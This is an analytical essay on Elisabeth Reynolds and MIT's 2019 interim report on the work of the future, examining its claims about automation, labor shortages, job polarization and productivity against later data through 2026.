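# Elisabeth Reynolds and MIT's 2019 interim report on the work of the future

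## Elisabeth Reynolds, the MIT task force and its 2019 report

*The Work of the Future: Shaping Technology and Institutions* is an interim report that the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future published in September 2019. The president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had convened the task force, a group of the university's professors, in 2018 to study how robots, artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies change jobs. Elisabeth Reynolds, a specialist in manufacturing and regional economic development, was its executive director. She wrote the report with the group's two chairs, the economist David Autor and David Mindell, an engineer and historian of technology. They argued that technology was not about to eliminate work, and that the problem in the United States was the quality of the jobs open to people without college degrees. The final report followed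 in November 2020.

Reynolds came to the subject through the study of firms and regions. She has a degree in government from Harvard, a master's in economics from the University of Montreal and a doctorate from MIT, and she became director of MIT's Industrial Performance Center in 2010, according to two short profiles, MIT Department of Urban Studies and Planning's *Elisabeth Reynolds* and WGBH's *Elisabeth Reynolds*. The center supports research on firms, industries and technological change. It grew out of an MIT study of American industry in the 1980s, according to the university's news release on the interim report, *MIT report examines how to make technology work for society* (Dizikes, 2019). Before MIT, Reynolds ran the city advisory practice of a nonprofit that works on jobs and business growth in urban areas, according to her biography on the website of the MIT Task Force on the Work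 of the Future. In 2019 she was also a lecturer in urban studies and planning.

The provost's letter launching the group, *MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future* (Schmidt, 2018), names its leaders as Autor and Mindell, the chairs, and Reynolds, the executive director. At the launch, Reynolds told MIT News that regions and countries differed considerably in how they were responding to worries about technology and work, and that the research should learn from those differences. The interim report does not divide its text among its three authors, so its claims belong to all of them, and readers looking for Reynolds's own views need to turn to what she said and wrote around the time of its release.

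### Why MIT convened the group

MIT's president, Rafael Reif, set out his reasons in a November 2017 speech, *Opening for “AI and the Future of Work” Conference* (Reif, 2017). He said chief executives kept telling him that they were laying off hundreds of people whose jobs had disappeared, while they also had hundreds of openings and could not find people with the right skills to fill them. He also cited a survey in which 72 percent of Americans were worried about a future where machines could do many human jobs. Reif thought that every earlier wave of technology had ended up producing more jobs than it destroyed, but many people feared that this one would be too fast and too uneven for that to be much comfort. He wanted "deliberate, coordinated action" of the kind that had eased earlier transitions. Two years later, in *The work of the future*, Reif (2019) gave another reason, which was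 that he had met many strong opinions and relatively little research.

The provost, Martin Schmidt, announced the task force on February 27, 2018, and asked it how new technologies are changing work and the skills it requires, how people can steer innovation so that it complements human abilities, and how civic institutions can spread the gains. The last two questions presuppose that people can steer technology and its proceeds, which the task force also concluded in 2019. The group therefore never set out to test that conclusion from a neutral position, though this does not make the conclusion wrong.

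The best-known number behind the public worry came from Frey and Osborne (2013). *The Future of Employment* estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand, giving an occupation a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do every task in the job and a 0 if not. They then took nine variables from a government database that describes the abilities each occupation requires. The variables stood for abilities that engineers had trouble automating, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. A statistical model estimated how the variables related to the labels in the 70 occupations, and then assigned each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. The 47 percent is the share of 2010 employment in occupations with a probability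 above 0.7.

This result is narrower than the headline suggests. On cases held back for testing, the model scored 0.894 at reproducing the hand labels, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the score measures agreement with the researchers' own judgments, since nobody could yet observe which occupations computers would take over. The time span was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to forecast changes in the mix of occupations, and that their analysis covered only the substitution effect, the replacement of existing human work by machines. They did not study whether firms would find it worthwhile to automate a job, or what new work might appear in the meantime. The task force named the study as the most prominent of the alarming forecasts that, in its view, offer "limited actionable information", because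 technology will affect all jobs in one way or another.

Wike and Stokes (2018), in *In Advanced and Emerging Economies Alike, Worries About Job Automation*, also reported a Pew Research Center survey of ten countries. The share of respondents who expected robots and computers to do much of the work that humans now do ranged from 65 percent in the United States to 91 percent in Greece. The task force gave the range as 65 to 90 percent in advanced economies and called the result a paradox because employment in the rich world had been rising for a decade.

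I​t is less of a paradox once one reads the question. Pew asked about the next 50 years, so a respondent could agree and still expect plenty of jobs in 2030. Only 15 percent of Americans thought the change would definitely happen, and the American figure dated from 2015. The answers about consequences are more telling. In the nine countries where Pew asked, roughly three quarters or more thought that ordinary people would have a hard time finding jobs. Just 25 percent of Americans expected new, better-paying ones. (The task force wrote that less than a third of respondents expected such jobs. That holds for the average across the ten countries, but not for Canada, Poland, Brazil or Japan.)

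The task force considered two explanations for the gloom. One was that the many "end of work" books and articles had drowned out the facts. The other, which it firmly favored, was that people had learned from four decades in which most of them gained little from technological progress.

### Who took part, and what kind of document it is

*Work of the Future Task Force report calls attention to exacerbated inequality*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, gives the report's release date as September 3, 2019. MIT News covered the report on September 4. MIT Technology Review quotes Reif's remarks at a briefing that MIT had scheduled for September 10 at the National Press Club in Washington. The task force's website dates the report November 1, which cannot be the day of release.

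Besides the three leaders, Dizikes counts 18 MIT professors from all five of the university's schools, eight graduate students, a research board of 14 scholars and an advisory board of 22. The professors included roboticists, economists, political scientists, a neuroscientist and an anthropologist. The advisory board included politicians from both parties and union leaders, among them the secretary-treasurer of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. It also had senior executives of companies that build or use automation, such as IBM, Ford and Amazon. One of Amazon's chief executives was therefore advising the authors, and the company's warehouse robots are one of the main examples in the interim report.

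The authors called their findings "preliminary insights" and said they wanted to help decision-makers ask the right questions. The report has 126 endnotes and mostly synthesizes published research, chiefly in labor economics. The new material comes from fieldwork in three areas where companies were adopting technology quickly: supply chains, manufacturing and vehicles. Members of the task force interviewed managers, many of them at small and mid-sized manufacturers in the Midwest and Northeast. None of these smaller firms reported replacing workers with new technology, and one owner said the firm had "never laid anyone off because of productivity".

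I would be wrong to lean hard on this.

The interim report does not state how many firms the researchers visited or how they chose them, and managers have reasons to describe their layoffs favorably. The task force acknowledged that the interviews took place during a long economic expansion and that the answers might differ in more ordinary times.

### The premise and the four pillars

The task force started from the value judgment that work is "intrinsically valuable to individuals and to society as a whole", and that the aim should be to improve it rather than eliminate it. Its reasons were partly practical, since people support families, save and pay for public goods through work. They were also partly moral, and the task force called a society unhealthy if the state meets all material needs and asks for no contribution in return. It acknowledged that much work has been terrible, from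 slavery and child labor to dangerous and demeaning jobs today. This premise led the task force to job quality, because counting jobs leaves out most of what is at stake if work matters for the purpose and esteem it can give.

Readers who would welcome a world with much less work will not accept this premise, and the task force did little to persuade them. It even granted that the loss of jobs to machines "is not bad news" if living standards rise, and it counted shorter hours and retirement in good health among the benefits of past technology. These readers can still accept the evidence on wages, but they lose the reason to prefer better jobs to, say, generous cash payments.

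On this premise the task force built an argument with four "empirical pillars":

1. Between 1940 and 1980, technological advances and well-functioning institutions in the United States brought rising productivity and fairly even wage gains.
2. After 1980 productivity kept rising, but the gains went so heavily to the top that the typical worker's earnings stagnated.
3. This was not inevitable, because other rich countries with the same technologies shared the gains more equally.
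4. For the next twenty years employers in industrialized countries will be short of workers, so policy should aim at the quality of jobs and not their quantity.

The first three are claims about the past, which data can confirm or refute. The fourth is a forecast, so it is empirical only in a loose sense.

### Three ways automation changes work

The task force distinguished three ways automation affects work, to get beyond counting threatened jobs. The familiar one is substitution, in which a machine takes over a task that a worker used to do. In complementarity, a technology makes workers more productive in tasks they still do. In new task creation, a technology creates new work that requires people.

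Computer-aided design (CAD) software, which architects use in place of paper drawing, shows how one technology can act through several channels at once. It substitutes for draftspersons, who produced the drawings, and complements architects, who can explore more designs and plan more complex buildings in less time. CAD also creates new tasks, though the task force did not include them in its example. People have to write and maintain the software, and the task force listed programming among the kinds of work that grew out of the spread of computers.

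Substitution usually benefits firms through higher profits and customers through lower prices, but it harms displaced workers, their families and their towns. Complementarity tends to raise the pay of the workers concerned, and it can also raise their number if a cheaper or better service attracts enough new customers. Cash machines illustrate how these effects can combine. They cut tellers per bank branch by about a third between 1988 and 2004, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and total teller employment rose slightly. Tellers' work shifted from handing out cash toward selling loans and credit cards.

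The task force thought that popular discussion recognized only substitution and was too pessimistic as a result. This is a fair criticism of how people read Frey and Osborne, whose study left out the other two channels by design. But the task force wrote that substitution is "less than half the story" without estimating the size of each channel, and a future technology could well have a different mix from CAD or the cash machine. The new jobs also do not necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. The task force gave the example of companies developing driverless vehicles, which were hiring "field autonomy technicians", few of whom would be former long-haul truck drivers.

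### Reynolds's own account

In the news release, Reynolds complained of "alarmist rhetoric about how the robots are coming" and said that MIT's job was to "cut through some of this hype". She wanted a "holistic perspective" that covered both the labor market and the technology. She also asked companies whether they would raise productivity in ways that improved quality, or only cut costs and bring in "marginally better technology".

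Reynolds's fullest statement is *7 Key Insights From The New MIT Report*, a summary for MIT Sloan, the university's business school. She first called the public's pessimism "grounded in reality", because recent technological progress had brought neither the productivity growth one would hope for nor shared prosperity. Second, she wrote that technology had contributed to polarization, though it was not the only cause. Third, an aging population made a shortage of jobs unlikely. Fourth, firms would adopt new technologies gradually. The last three points were remedies: training for workers, a better balance between incentives for capital and for labor, and investment in advanced technology together with new ways of organizing work around it.

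Reynolds's attack on the hype is consistent with her defense of the pessimism. By "hype" she meant claims about how many jobs machines would take and how soon, while the pessimism she defended was about who had gained from technology so far.

Reynolds described demographic change as one of the few things that anyone can confidently predict, but she called AI's broader effect on work "more uncertain", noting that machine learning, unlike earlier automation, also affects the jobs of highly educated workers. On corporate governance, she went further than the joint report she was summarizing. The report calls the American devotion to shareholder value "due for reevaluation", whereas Reynolds wrote that "we need to return to stakeholder capitalism", in which workers and communities count alongside shareholders.

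Her most concrete comments were about driverless vehicles, which she told The Tech she thought were "relatively far off". She said truck drivers at the time were less at risk than those of ten years later, and that the country did not have enough of them.

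## Would technology leave too few jobs?

The shortage of truck drivers that Reynolds mentioned fits the interim report's wider forecast of a labor shortage. The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future predicted that industrialized countries would have "more job openings than workers to fill them" over two decades. It attributed this to slower growth of the labor force, a rising ratio of retirees to workers, and tighter immigration policies. Automation would mostly help in this forecast by doing some of the work for which employers could not find people.

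Read literally, the forecast compares the number of vacancies with the number of people available to fill them. The United States already had more vacancies than unemployed people when the report came out, so the task force was predicting that this boom-time condition would last and hold across the rich world. But an employer can always have vacancies at a wage nobody will accept. The firms the task force interviewed were struggling to find and keep workers "at current wages", and a firm in that position can offer more. If workers are scarce everywhere, pay rises until some employers withdraw their vacancies. A real shortage should therefore show up in pay at least as much as in vacancies.

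Demographic trends alone cannot justify the forecast. If the labor force grew by half a percent a year while machines eliminated 2 percent of jobs a year, and no new jobs replaced them, workers would be plentiful however old the population was. So the task force also needed to claim that new demand for human work roughly makes up for the tasks machines take over, and that machines spread slowly.

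### Can new work make up for lost work?

Bank tellers are the task force's clearest example of work surviving automation. Each branch had a third fewer tellers, so banks needed about 50% more branches to employ the same number overall. By 2004 they had opened slightly more than that. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, gave MIT Technology Review a similar account that runs to 2010.

The number of tellers fell steeply after 2010, as customers began banking by phone and computer. Cash machines had taken over one task inside branches, but online banking made branches less necessary. The example shows that automation can leave employment intact for decades if customers want much more of a service once it becomes cheaper, but that this effect can end.

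The same logic held in Amazon's warehouses. Engineers there gave robots the simple job of moving goods, which people had done on foot, and left picking and packing to people. Each shipment then needed less labor, but internet shopping raised the number of shipments so much that supply chains added thousands of jobs. The task force cautioned that without the robots, Amazon might have hired more people, or hired the same number and grown more slowly.

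In these examples, demand grew for an existing service. The task force also argued that technology creates new tasks. The nineteenth century brought jobs for telegraph workers and electrical engineers, office and medical work grew as machines replaced farm labor, and programming and data analysis followed more recently. In an endnote, the task force quoted Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo, who argue that new tasks offset displacement when they are tasks "in which labor has a comparative advantage", meaning tasks that people do relatively well compared with machines.

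That condition is the weakest part of the argument. The task force itself says that automation moved people's advantage over the years from physical work to cognitive work. Machine learning, in which software learns from data, is now moving into cognitive work too. If machines can also do the new tasks, those tasks will not necessarily create new jobs.

Economists reply that even if machines were better at everything, there would be work for people as long as machines and computing power were scarce, because it would be most profitable to reserve them for what they do best. The reply is sound, but it guarantees only that some work would exist, not that anyone could live on the pay. The task force did not claim that the old pattern must continue, and its evidence could not have established that.

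### How quickly do machines spread?

The task force headed its discussion of robots "The Robots Are Coming, But Slowly". Robots were expensive, inflexible and hard to fit into existing workplaces, and large ones were dangerous to the people around them. Setting up a robot also cost a lot, and a company could recover that cost only over many operations. Small and mid-sized manufacturers tend to make many different products in small batches, so buying one often made no sense for them.

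Suzanne Berger, a political scientist on the task force, had the most direct evidence. Between 2009 and 2012 she had co-chaired an MIT project whose researchers visited small and medium-sized factories across the country, and in 2019 her team began revisiting them. The researchers had read forecasts like Frey and Osborne's and expected bad news. But Berger told MIT Technology Review that only two of about three dozen companies had bought robots, and almost every company employed more people than seven years earlier. Some had trouble finding even workers without special skills.

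Owners who wanted robots often lacked the large orders or long contracts that would have paid for them, and lenders considered the firms too risky. An Arizona metalworking company bought two robots, but one, a welding robot, had done "almost nothing" for seven years. The other, for nickel plating, took 22 months to get working because the company had to figure out how to run it with its own staff. By contrast, Berger's earlier project had found that firms in Germany drew on public funds, outside experts and training programs when they wanted to expand into something new.

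The visits are good evidence that small American factories were not buying robots. They are much weaker evidence about what robots do to jobs, since about 34 of the firms had no robots. A team that revisits firms also finds only the ones that survived. If a company closed after losing its customers to a more automated rival, its workers lost their jobs to automation, but the visits would miss those losses. The visits, like the task force's other interviews, also came late in a boom.

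Acemoglu and Restrepo avoided some of these problems in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), an earlier version of which the task force cited. They compared US local labor markets between 1990 and 2007, some of which had far more of the industries that were adopting robots. This method counts everyone in an area, including people whose employers had closed. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent.

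This result should count for more than the factory visits in judging the effect of robots. The two findings are compatible, because robots were concentrated in a few industries, above all car making, and rare in shops like those Berger visited. The task force accepted that robots had displaced production workers and reduced employment and earnings around large plants. It called the effects on the whole economy "modest so far", which was fair for 2019, but they were modest because there were few robots. If robots become cheap and flexible enough for small firms, the effects may not stay modest.

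### Radiologists and driverless cars

The task force made a different argument about machine learning, that software automates tasks but seldom whole occupations. It knew of no occupation that machine learning had fully automated. Interpreting x-ray images is one of dozens of tasks in a radiologist's job, and doing it faster might make the others more valuable.

This is correct, but it does not guarantee that hospitals will need as many radiologists. If software halves the time that a hospital's radiologists spend on images, the hospital can employ fewer of them unless it orders more scans, so the outcome depends on demand, as it did for bank tellers. So far demand has been strong. American training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, according to Deena Mousa's *The Algorithm Will See You Now* (2025), although radiology had more approved AI products than any other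 field of medicine.

Driverless vehicles were the task force's main test case for AI and robotics together. More than three million people in the United States drove commercial vehicles for a living, so a sudden switch would be very disruptive, while a slow one would let drivers retire and younger people go into other work. In 2019 developers were postponing their launch dates, restricting vehicles to fixed routes or turning to systems that assist a driver. The task force concluded that a "rapid and total transition" was highly unlikely. It cited a 2018 study which found that job losses would peak around 2045 even with the fastest adoption of driverless cars and trucks. That is some years after the two-decade labor-shortage forecast ends.

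The task force expected automation that helps drivers to spread faster than cars that need no driver, and measured by the number of vehicles, it has. But Waymo, a sister company of Google, has carried paying passengers without a driver in parts of the Phoenix area since 2020, and it now does so in several American cities. Such a company can expand without hiring drivers, and how fast it expands now depends mostly on money, permits and public trust.

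### The missing case of software

Most of the reasons for slow adoption so far are about hardware. The task force noted that robots spread more slowly than "software-only products like apps". It also wrote that the barriers to using machine learning were "rapidly coming down" because cloud services were putting it within reach of small firms. These remarks suggest that AI software could spread fast.

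Some obstacles remain even for software. Companies have to collect usable data, redesign their work around the new tool and be able to explain decisions that have legal or life-or-death consequences. One expert in factory software told the researchers, "If I connect the chaos in my plant, I have only connected chaos." These obstacles are mostly organizational, but better software can reduce some of them. For example, a model that reads ordinary documents can work with messier data than earlier models could.

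The task force also underestimated how fast the software would improve. It described artificial general intelligence as a "truly artificial human-like brain" and as a goal "that experts agree is far in the future". The machine-learning successes it listed were mostly narrow, such as image classification, face recognition and translation. In 2026 a single general-purpose model can write working software, translate, analyze a contract and carry out long assignments on its own. People disagree about whether to call this general intelligence, but experts no longer agree that general intelligence is far off.

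The task force thought the world was "a long way" from AI that could read the news, re-plan supply chains around events such as Brexit and adapt production accordingly. That remark has dated too. Today's models can do the reading and draft the plan, though changing what happens on the factory floor still takes people and equipment. The robotics professor Rodney Brooks, an adviser to the task force, favored a harder standard that software alone cannot meet: the work of a home health aide, who physically helps a frail person, notices changes and talks to family and doctors.

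The task force was better at predicting which jobs AI would affect. It expected declining demand for back-office and phone support, transcription, translation, customer service, credit monitoring and many financial tasks. It admitted it had "no definitive evidence" on whether AI had affected the labor market by 2019, though it thought a large effect unlikely.

Later research has not settled the matter. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to less exposed workers, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard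 linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects on either larger than about 1 percent. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, examined the whole American labor market in October 2025 and found no discernible disruption in the mix of occupations since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Firms can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, which would hardly change the pay and hours of people already in work. Young workers in exposed occupations are also too small a group to change national totals much. Still, the American payroll study cannot fully separate the effects of AI from other things that hurt young graduates in the same years, such as the end of a technology hiring boom. All three studies also cover a period before the models of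 2026, and the Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024.

### The aging workforce

The demographic claim has the strongest statistical support. The American labor force grew by an average of 1.2 percent a year from 1996 to 2006 and 0.5 percent a year over the next decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles these figures, projected about the same rate for 2016 to 2026. It expected workers aged 55 and over to make up 24.8 percent of the labor force by 2026, up from 16.8 percent in 2006. There were 24 people aged 65 or over for every 100 people aged 25 to 64 in 2000, and the task force expected 44 by 2040.

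Aging should make workers scarce, because retired people stop working but still buy things and need more care. The task force added that young Americans were becoming better educated, so fewer of them would look for manual and personal-care jobs.

Two things work against the forecast labor shortage. A population that grows more slowly needs fewer new houses, schools and shops, which reduces the demand for labor. Scarcity also encourages employers to automate, as the task force argued with Japan as its example, and firms told its researchers that difficulty finding workers was a reason to invest in machines. The worse the shortage gets, the less safe it is to assume, as the forecast does, that automation will be slow.

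The task force used production work to show how an occupation can shrink and still need new workers. The bureau projected that production work would lose 406,000 jobs between 2016 and 2026. Over the same years, the task force wrote, 1.97 million production workers would reach or pass retirement age, so firms would have to hire 1.52 million new ones. But 1.97 million minus 406,000 is 1.56 million. The error probably comes from endnote 86, which gives 1.52 million as the number of production workers aged 55 to 64. The note also lists 367,000 aged 65 and over, which brings the total to only 1.89 million. Subtracting the lost jobs from that total would leave about 1.48 million.

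None of these corrections changes the point much. A larger problem is the assumption that people stop working at retirement age, since the 367,000 had already reached it and were still working. Replacement openings also differ from net new jobs. A young person looking for a first job can fill the vacancy a retiring machinist leaves, so replacement openings matter when deciding whether to train machinists. But they don't add to the total number of jobs, and production employment still falls by 406,000.

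The task force's other example was health care, where the projection was a net gain of 2.4 million jobs, or 18 percent, over the decade. The task force described this as more than seven times the growth rate of overall employment, which cannot be right, because the bureau projected growth of about 7 percent for all occupations. A sevenfold difference would mean that total employment grew by only about 2.6 percent in ten years, more slowly than the labor force, leaving a surplus of workers.

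### The American labor market in late 2026

Seven of the twenty years have passed. Rainey reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent, because the labor force shrank by about 178,000. In *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?* (2026), the economist Justin Wolfers looked back to 2000 and found only one earlier quarter in which job growth was this weak and unemployment fell.

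Taken literally, the forecast just about holds. Employers had 7.7 million openings in October, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), and 6.9 million people were unemployed in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which gives about 1.1 openings per unemployed person. The forecast did not hold a year earlier. Irwin (2026) showed in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the openings rate had dropped to 4 percent in December 2025, and Wolfers put unemployment at about 4.5 percent at the end of that year. Those rates imply roughly 0.9 openings per unemployed person.

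The supply of workers has shrunk more than the task force expected. According to Rainey, the labor force fell by 1 million people, or about 0.6 percent, over the previous year, whereas the official projection had been growth of about 0.5 percent. Immigration is an important reason. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, told Xinhua for *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that with net immigration close to zero, 47,000 new jobs a month were enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising. *Welcome to the new zero* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that some economists put the necessary number near zero. The task force deserves some credit for having named restrictive immigration policy as a cause of worker scarcity. But the labor force also shrinks when people give up looking for work, which is a sign of too few suitable jobs.

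Demand for workers has been weak as well. Employers added only 9,700 jobs a month in 2025, which ABC News attributed to high interest rates and uncertain trade policy. They added an average of 71,000 a month in 2026, according to Xinhua. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, helped by a boom in AI investment. Such strong growth with so little hiring is consistent with technology replacing workers, but also with workers being hard to find.

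Irwin noted that openings rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, though these fields seem especially vulnerable to AI. These vacancies do not look like a collapse of office work, and layoffs stayed near historic lows. But the hiring rate did not change, so many of the openings had yet to be filled.

The task force's claim about the supply of workers has held up best of its three supporting claims. Its claim that deployment would be slow held for robots in small factories up to 2019 and has held for driverless vehicles since then, but it was never well supported for software. It is hard to tell from the unemployment rate whether new work is making up for lost work, because a shrinking labor force can keep unemployment low even when employers create hardly any jobs. The figures do show that the mass unemployment that the alarming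 forecasts led people to fear by now has not happened.

The figures on wages and quitting also give little support to the idea of a severe shortage of workers. Employers desperate for people would probably raise pay faster than prices, but hourly wages rose by 3 percent in the year to November 2026 while prices rose by about 3.7 percent, according to Rainey. The average worker's pay therefore bought less than a year before. Workers were also less willing to quit, which usually means they doubt they could find a better job.

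## Job quality, employment polarization and unequal pay

The interim report describes a good job as one that offers decent pay, security and the prospect of a career. The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future saw plenty of good careers for highly educated people and plenty of jobs for everyone else, but few good careers for people without a degree or solid vocational training. Its statistics on job quality are nearly all about earnings, with little on how predictable people's hours are, how safe they are at work or whether they move up from entry-level jobs. This is a narrow measure for a group that valued work partly for the purpose and esteem it gives. In its final report, the task force broadened its view slightly and warned of pressure on skills and benefits as well as wages.

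Among men without college degrees who worked full-time, inflation-adjusted weekly earnings were 10 to 20 percent lower in 2018 than in 1980. SciTechDaily gives a similar figure for men who did not finish high school, a fall of 15 percent since 1980. Weekly earnings leave out health insurance and pensions, which are part of what employers pay for labor. Also, as more people went to college, the men left without degrees were probably increasingly those who would have earned less anyway. Both effects make the fall look worse than it was for a given kind of worker, but they would have to be very large to turn it into healthy growth.

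Women without degrees did better, though the earnings of those with a high school education or less were below their 1980 level for more than 15 years. The gap between black and white workers' earnings was 27 percent in 1980 and no smaller in 2015.

### Polarization of jobs and of wages

Employment polarization means that high-paid and low-paid occupations gain a larger share of employment while middle-skill jobs lose share. The task force reported that middle-skill jobs in sales, office support, production, craft and repair fell from 38 percent of employment in 1970 to 23 percent in 2016. It attributed this decline mainly to computers, which are good at tasks that follow explicit rules, as many in these occupations do. Computers are much worse at the dexterity and face-to-face contact that cleaning or care work requires, and they make professionals more productive.

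Wage polarization means that pay grows faster at the top and the bottom than in the middle. The task force did not document this, and little of it occurred. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, by Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel, the gap between middle and low wages widened in the 1980s and was flat or declining for the next 30 years, while the gap between high and middle wages kept growing.

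Employment polarization does not always bring wage polarization. Weaker demand for clerks and machinists should lower their pay relative to everyone else's, but displaced clerks also compete for jobs in shops and care homes, which holds down pay there. Cerina, Moro and Rendall, in *A Note on Employment and Wage Polarization in the US*, found that a similar degree of employment polarization can appear with or without wage polarization, depending on the years studied.

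The task force documented a growing college wage gap, the difference in pay between people with and without degrees. It wrote that polarization contributed to this gap. It also acknowledged in an endnote that the number of new graduates grew more slowly after 1980, which made graduates scarcer and raised their relative pay.

### Productivity and pay

Labor productivity, the output of an hour's work, rose by 75 percent between 1973 and 2016, while the median worker's compensation rose by 11 percent. Had median compensation kept pace, it would have been about 58 percent higher in 2016. The task force took these numbers from a 2017 paper by the economists Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, *Productivity and Pay: Is the Link Broken?*

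The task force also wrote that "the compensation of workers" rose by only 12 percent. That figure covers only production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up about four-fifths of private-sector employees, though the wording suggests an average for everyone. Average compensation for all workers must have risen more, since the task force noted elsewhere that it largely tracked productivity until 2000. Most of the gap therefore opened up among workers, as gains by the highest-paid raised the average faster than the median. Since 2000, labor's falling share of national income has widened the gap further.

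Stansbury and Summers also asked whether productivity growth still raises typical pay. It could do so even as the gap between productivity and pay widens, if something else is pushing pay down. *Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada* (Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers, 2021) updated the test by comparing changes in productivity growth with changes in pay growth, using three-year averages and adjusting for unemployment. In the United States, an extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with median compensation growing 0.5 to 0.7 points faster.

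The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with ties to labor unions, had already disputed the 2017 results in *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings*. It argued that small changes in how the unemployment variable enters the calculation substantially weaken some of them. This is a reasonable worry, because the variable is meant to account for booms, when productivity and pay can both rise without one causing the other. If the link is real, faster productivity growth would still help ordinary workers, as the task force assumed, but it would not close the gap.

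The link also counts against one version of the technology explanation, in which the same innovations raise productivity and hold down typical pay. If that were true, the median worker should not do well in years of fast productivity growth.

### So-so technology

A technology can displace workers without raising productivity much. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a so-so technology. The task force used the idea to explain why productivity growth had been slow since the mid-2000s, even though new technology seemed to be displacing so many cashiers, machine operators and secretaries.

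The 2019 interim report gives electric lighting as an example of a technology whose gains were large and widely shared, although some workers in gas lighting lost out. Electric lighting let factories run around the clock and people do precise work faster, and it reduced smoke and the risk of fire. Self-checkout, by contrast, mostly moves the job of scanning groceries from a practiced cashier to an amateur customer.

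The benefits of automating a job depend partly on how much money it saves. Suppose a cashier costs a shop $20 an hour. A machine that does the same work for $18 eliminates the job but saves only $2, too little to cut prices much or create demand for other workers. A machine that does it for $5 also eliminates the job, but the $15 saved can make groceries cheaper and leave shoppers with money to spend on other things.

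The task force argued mainly from quality instead. It pointed out that kiosks don't improve the service, and that stores install them because the labor savings outweigh the customers' frustration. But it conceded in an endnote that Walmart greatly raised productivity by selling lower-quality goods with limited service at extremely low prices. By that standard a clumsy kiosk could also be a real productivity gain if it made shopping cheap enough, and another endnote grants that many customers might prefer the kiosk to paying extra for a clerk. The task force had no estimate of the savings, so it did not show that self-checkout is so-so. (Official statistics don't help much, because they ignore the unpaid time customers spend scanning.)

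A so-so technology still raises productivity a little, so it can't cause a slowdown unless it takes the place of something better.

Later work by Acemoglu offers a stronger mechanism. Firms have often automated to replace workers who earn more than the market rate for their qualifications, according to daily.dev's *Study*, a summary of an MIT article. If a worker earns $30 an hour but could earn only $20 elsewhere, a machine that costs $25 an hour raises the firm's profits, yet the economy spends $25 to free up labor worth $20. The study estimates that such choices offset 60 to 90 percent of automation's potential productivity gains. It attributes 52 percent of the growth in US income inequality from 1980 to 2016 to automation, including about 10 percentage points from replacing workers paid above the market rate. These numbers depend on an economic model, but the mechanism explains how displacement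 and poor productivity growth could occur together.

The task force also mentioned a rival explanation by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who think that firms first spend heavily on reorganizing their work, which depresses measured productivity, and see the gains from new technology only years later. In 2019 this explanation and so-so technology fit the data about equally well, but only the first implied a later surge in productivity.

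### Trade with China

American manufacturing employment fell by a third, from 17.4 million in January 1999 to 11.5 million in January 2010. The task force attributed the decline to surging imports from China and the outsourcing of production there. But 2.5 million of the 5.9 million jobs were lost after January 2007, a period that includes the deepest recession in decades. Autor, Acemoglu and three colleagues estimated in a 2016 paper that Chinese competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs outside manufacturing. That was a huge loss for the towns concerned, but far smaller than the total decline in manufacturing employment.

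Economists disagree about whether trade or automation has hurt workers more. In the Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017), Mishel and Bivens used Acemoglu and Restrepo's own estimates to calculate that Chinese imports reduced employment four times as much per year as robots did between 1999 and 2007. In Marketplace's *Automation is replacing more workers than outsourcing, study says* (2021), however, Acemoglu called offshoring the smaller factor because it affected fewer industries. Mishel and Bivens compared trade only with robots, which are a small part of automation, while Acemoglu was talking about all of it. Neither comparison supports trade with China as an explanation for the 1980s, when pay had already begun to stagnate and Chinese imports were still small.

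### Institutions and other countries

Institutional changes better match the wage trends of the 1980s. Congress left the federal minimum wage at $3.35 from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose, and low wages fell furthest behind middle wages in those years. Union membership dropped from 20.1 percent of employees in 1983 to 10.3 percent in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The task force thought collective bargaining had helped tie wages to productivity after World War II, and that weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage left ordinary workers less able to bargain for their share.

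The report's main evidence that institutions matter was a comparison of the United States with countries such as Germany, Japan, Canada and Sweden, which had similar productivity growth but shared the gains more evenly. Greater inequality in the United States did not come with greater upward mobility. Among American children born into the poorest fifth of families, 7.5 percent reach the richest fifth, compared with 9 percent in the United Kingdom, 11.7 percent in Denmark and 13.5 percent in Canada. If parents' income made no difference, the figure would be 20 percent in every country.

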